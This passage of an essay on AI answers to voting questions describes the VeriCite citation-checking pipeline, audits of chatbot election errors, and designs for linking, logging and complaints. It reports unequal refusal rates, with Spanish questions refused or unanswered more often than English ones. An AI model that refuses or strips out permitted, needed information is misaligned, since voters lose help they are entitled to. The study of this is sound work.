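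However, citation F1 measures support, so the improvement doesn't show that the citations became more faithful. The reward also has the same weakness as the removal test. If the model has memorised the statement, the reward is nearly the same for a good citation as for a bad one.

Training models to cite can also fail to improve how well their citations support their answers. Qian and colleagues tested APO, which trains models on preferences about cited answers and rewards them sentence by sentence. With all five models, APO produced a lower average citation F1 than instructing the model to cite and showing it two examples.

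### How VeriCite checks an answer

VeriCite checks the model's output without changing the model. Like an ordinary retrieval system, it first gives the model a question and five passages and asks for an answer with citations. It then splits this draft into statements and uses an entailment checker called TRUE to check whether the passages cited for each statement, taken together, imply it. VeriCite discards any statement that fails.

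The model then classifies each passage separately by whether it helps to answer the question, and if it does, answers from that passage alone. TRUE checks these new statements too. The software attaches the passage's number to those that pass, so the model doesn't have to keep track of their sources.

Finally, the model merges the surviving statements from both stages into one answer. It is told to put them in a sensible order, remove repetition and combine citations without changing the meaning.

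Compared with simply instructing the model to cite, VeriCite raised average citation F1 by 6 to 12 points, depending on the model. Even so, the best average was only 59.0. Qian and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed, using Llama 3 8B on a set of ambiguous factual questions:

| Version | Correctness | Citation recall | Citation precision | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
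| Full VeriCite | 41.6 | 81.1 | 74.6 | 77.7 |
| Without the draft answer | 39.2 | 76.1 | 71.2 | 73.6 |
| Without the separate passages | 38.6 | 79.4 | 71.8 | 75.4 |
| Without the entailment checks | 41.6 | 71.0 | 67.0 | 68.9 |

Removing the checks made the citations much worse but barely changed the correctness of the answers.

The standard scoring method for these tests also uses TRUE, which could inflate the score of a system that already used TRUE to filter its statements. A further test suggests that this doesn't fully explain the score. On 200 questions, Qian and colleagues replaced TRUE with the much larger model DeepSeek-R1, and citation F1 fell only from 80.0 to 79.2. When Llama checked its own statements, F1 fell to 73.0.

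VeriCite did worse on questions that need an explanation. On a set from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", all five models gave less complete answers with VeriCite than with ordinary prompting. A useful explanation often includes a connecting step that no passage states, and a strict checker may delete it. Some models also had trouble with questions that combine facts from several passages. If one passage names a film's director and another gives the director's birthplace, neither passage alone is enough to establish where the film's director was born.

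VeriCite does not check the merged answer, so the model could still introduce an error while rewriting statements that had passed. An operator could run the checker once more, but this would add to the delay. With five passages, VeriCite already needs up to twelve calls to the language model instead of one, though some of them can run at the same time.

Even a perfect final check would have let the old Arizona deadline through if a retrieved page stated it. It also wouldn't detect that a claim was written from memory if the claim happened to agree with the cited page.

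### Should a chatbot answer voters or send them elsewhere?

The largest recent test of voting answers comes from the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. It covers ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, and Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that in an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. About 5.9% could have caused a voter to, for example, miss a deadline or go to vote on the wrong day. The share of wrong or outdated answers was about 33% for Claude, 25% for Copilot and 10% for ChatGPT.

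According to Gardner, the choice of product mattered more than the question. Across all the questions, including those about candidates, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error, and three quarters of these errors came from Claude and Copilot. These figures are from an interim report, and the nonprofit planned to publish its full methodology in November.

De la Fuente and colleagues found that 12% of the English answers to ordinary voting questions were outdated or inaccurate, and another 16% left out something a voter needed. GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% of its answers accurate and complete. The researchers used developer interfaces for five of their six models, so their results may not match what voters see. States United found no factual errors in early 2026, but it asked simpler questions, such as the date of the general election. De la Fuente and colleagues deliberately chose states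 with changing or disputed rules.

Whether the model searches clearly matters. Only a third of the answers without citations in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* were complete, probably because the model had not searched. Among those in Spanish, fewer than one in ten were complete. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that two Claude models searched the web for 92% and 95% of test questions about the US midterms. The few questions for which they didn't search may still produce a disproportionate share of the bad answers.

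Among models that searched, more links did not guarantee a better answer. Gemini and GPT-5.5 gave the most accurate answers, although Gemini cited about three times as many sources and relied far less on government sites.

The alternative is to send voters to someone who maintains the information. Anthropic once said it redirected voters because it didn't train its models often enough to provide real-time election information. Claude can now search, but its website still displays a banner that links to TurboVote, a voter information service from the nonprofit Democracy Works. States United recommends such banners because they sit outside the generated text and stay in place when its format changes. But a banner doesn't correct a wrong answer below it, and a voter who believes the answer has little reason to click.

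OpenAI and Google have tried to combine the two approaches. *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how ChatGPT directly shows Democracy Works' information on registration, deadlines and polling places, with links to official sources. *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (Richardson, 2026) announces a similar feature for Google's AI Overviews, AI Mode and Gemini, using data from Democracy Works and from state and local governments. If the software copies a deadline from such a database unchanged, the result is much like a quotation, because someone outside the AI company maintains the deadline and can correct it for everyone at once.

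The data helps only if it reaches the answer. Schaul and Duncan (2026) examined more than 3,000 guides from six chatbots for the Washington Post article *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*. ChatGPT listed a Missouri Senate race that did not exist, and Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office. OpenAI's and Anthropic's partnerships had not prevented these errors. Many of the chatbots' mistakes came from cited websites that appeared to contain AI-generated text.

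The best approach is probably to copy dates, places and requirements from official data, and let the model write only the explanation around them. If the system can't find the official data, it should send the voter to the election office instead of taking the details from other pages.

### The case against showing only links

Showing only links would prevent a chatbot from inventing a Senate race, but would leave many voters without help. Someone given nine or ten links has to work out which page is official, which is current and which applies to them. People with little time, poor eyesight or limited reading skills may give up.

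Language is another barrier. Gardner reports that only 15% of the official-source citations in Spanish answers led to a page in Spanish. A Spanish speaker who follows a bare link to an English page may not be able to read it, but a generated answer can explain it to them.

Some questions also have no single page that answers them. In Pennsylvania, a voter who forgets to date the outer envelope of a mail ballot needs to know both the state's instructions and a 2025 court ruling that a missing date alone cannot disqualify a valid ballot. A good answer would connect the two, because a link to the instructions alone might convince the voter that the ballot won't count.

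These are strong objections, but the questions that most need an explanation are also the ones that models often get wrong. All six models in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* gave an outdated answer to the Pennsylvania question in at least one language. When asked whether an Ohio voter who had missed the deadline for updating their address could still vote, they gave inaccurate or outdated answers in 7 of 12 cases.

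Links alone work best when one official tool gives the answer, as with polling places. ChatGPT already seems to follow this pattern to some extent. States United found that it mentioned the state's election site in 88.2% of its answers about the nearest polling place, but in only 33.6% of its other answers. For harder questions, a generated explanation is useful if the voter can see the official wording next to it.

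### Keeping records and handling complaints

Some answers will be wrong under any of these designs, so the operator also needs a way to find out what went wrong. It should keep the answer, the model version and the exact text of the pages the model received. A link isn't enough, because the page may change before someone complains. Thousands of answers can refer to one saved copy of a page, so storage needn't be a serious obstacle. But these copies may raise copyright questions, and the operator would have to delete them after a reasonable period.

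Suppose the Arizona voter complains that a chatbot gave her the wrong deadline. A reviewer compares the answer with the saved pages. If the pages gave the right deadline, the operator caused the error and has to correct it, including in reworded versions of the same answer. If an official page gave the old deadline, the operator should tell the election office and stop using the page for that question until someone fixes it. Either way, the voter should get a reply explaining where the mistake came from, in time to meet the real deadline.

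De la Fuente and colleagues found that many errors came from specific sources that someone could correct, and they want developers to give election officials and researchers clearer channels for reporting errors. The UK's attribution rule doesn't require such channels. An election office is well placed to use them because it knows the election rules and can test chatbots before voters start asking questions.

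Besides the final answer, auditors should be able to see which searches the system ran, which passages it rejected and which statements a checker removed. De la Fuente and colleagues suspected that the models missed the Arizona deadline because current information was hard to find. A log of these steps could have shown whether the system failed to find the temporary law or found it and did not use it. Opening every log would expose people's private questions, but an operator could mostly avoid this by giving auditors full logs only for the test questions they submit themselves.

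Finally, a system should leave out a statement if it finds no source for it, and decline to answer if nothing useful remains. This is difficult because how often a system declines depends on the model as well as on the evidence. Khan and Bhuyan gave four related models the same retrieved passages for each question and told them to reply "I don't know" when the passages were not enough. The rate of such replies ranged from 15% to 52%.

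Refusals can also affect some groups more than others. In Gardner's test, 32% of voting questions asked in Spanish ended in a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

Deleting an unsupported sentence from an answer can be worse than refusing to answer. In Utah, officials ask mail voters to write four identifying digits on their ballot, but in 2026 they could still count a ballot without them by checking the signature. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, nine answers to general questions about mail voting mentioned the digits, but only four explained that officials could check the signature instead. If a checker deleted that explanation because the cited page didn't mention it, every remaining statement would have a source, but a voter who had left out the digits might wrongly conclude that the ballot wouldn't count. The system should instead tell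 the voter that it couldn't confirm what happens when the digits are missing, and link to the election office.
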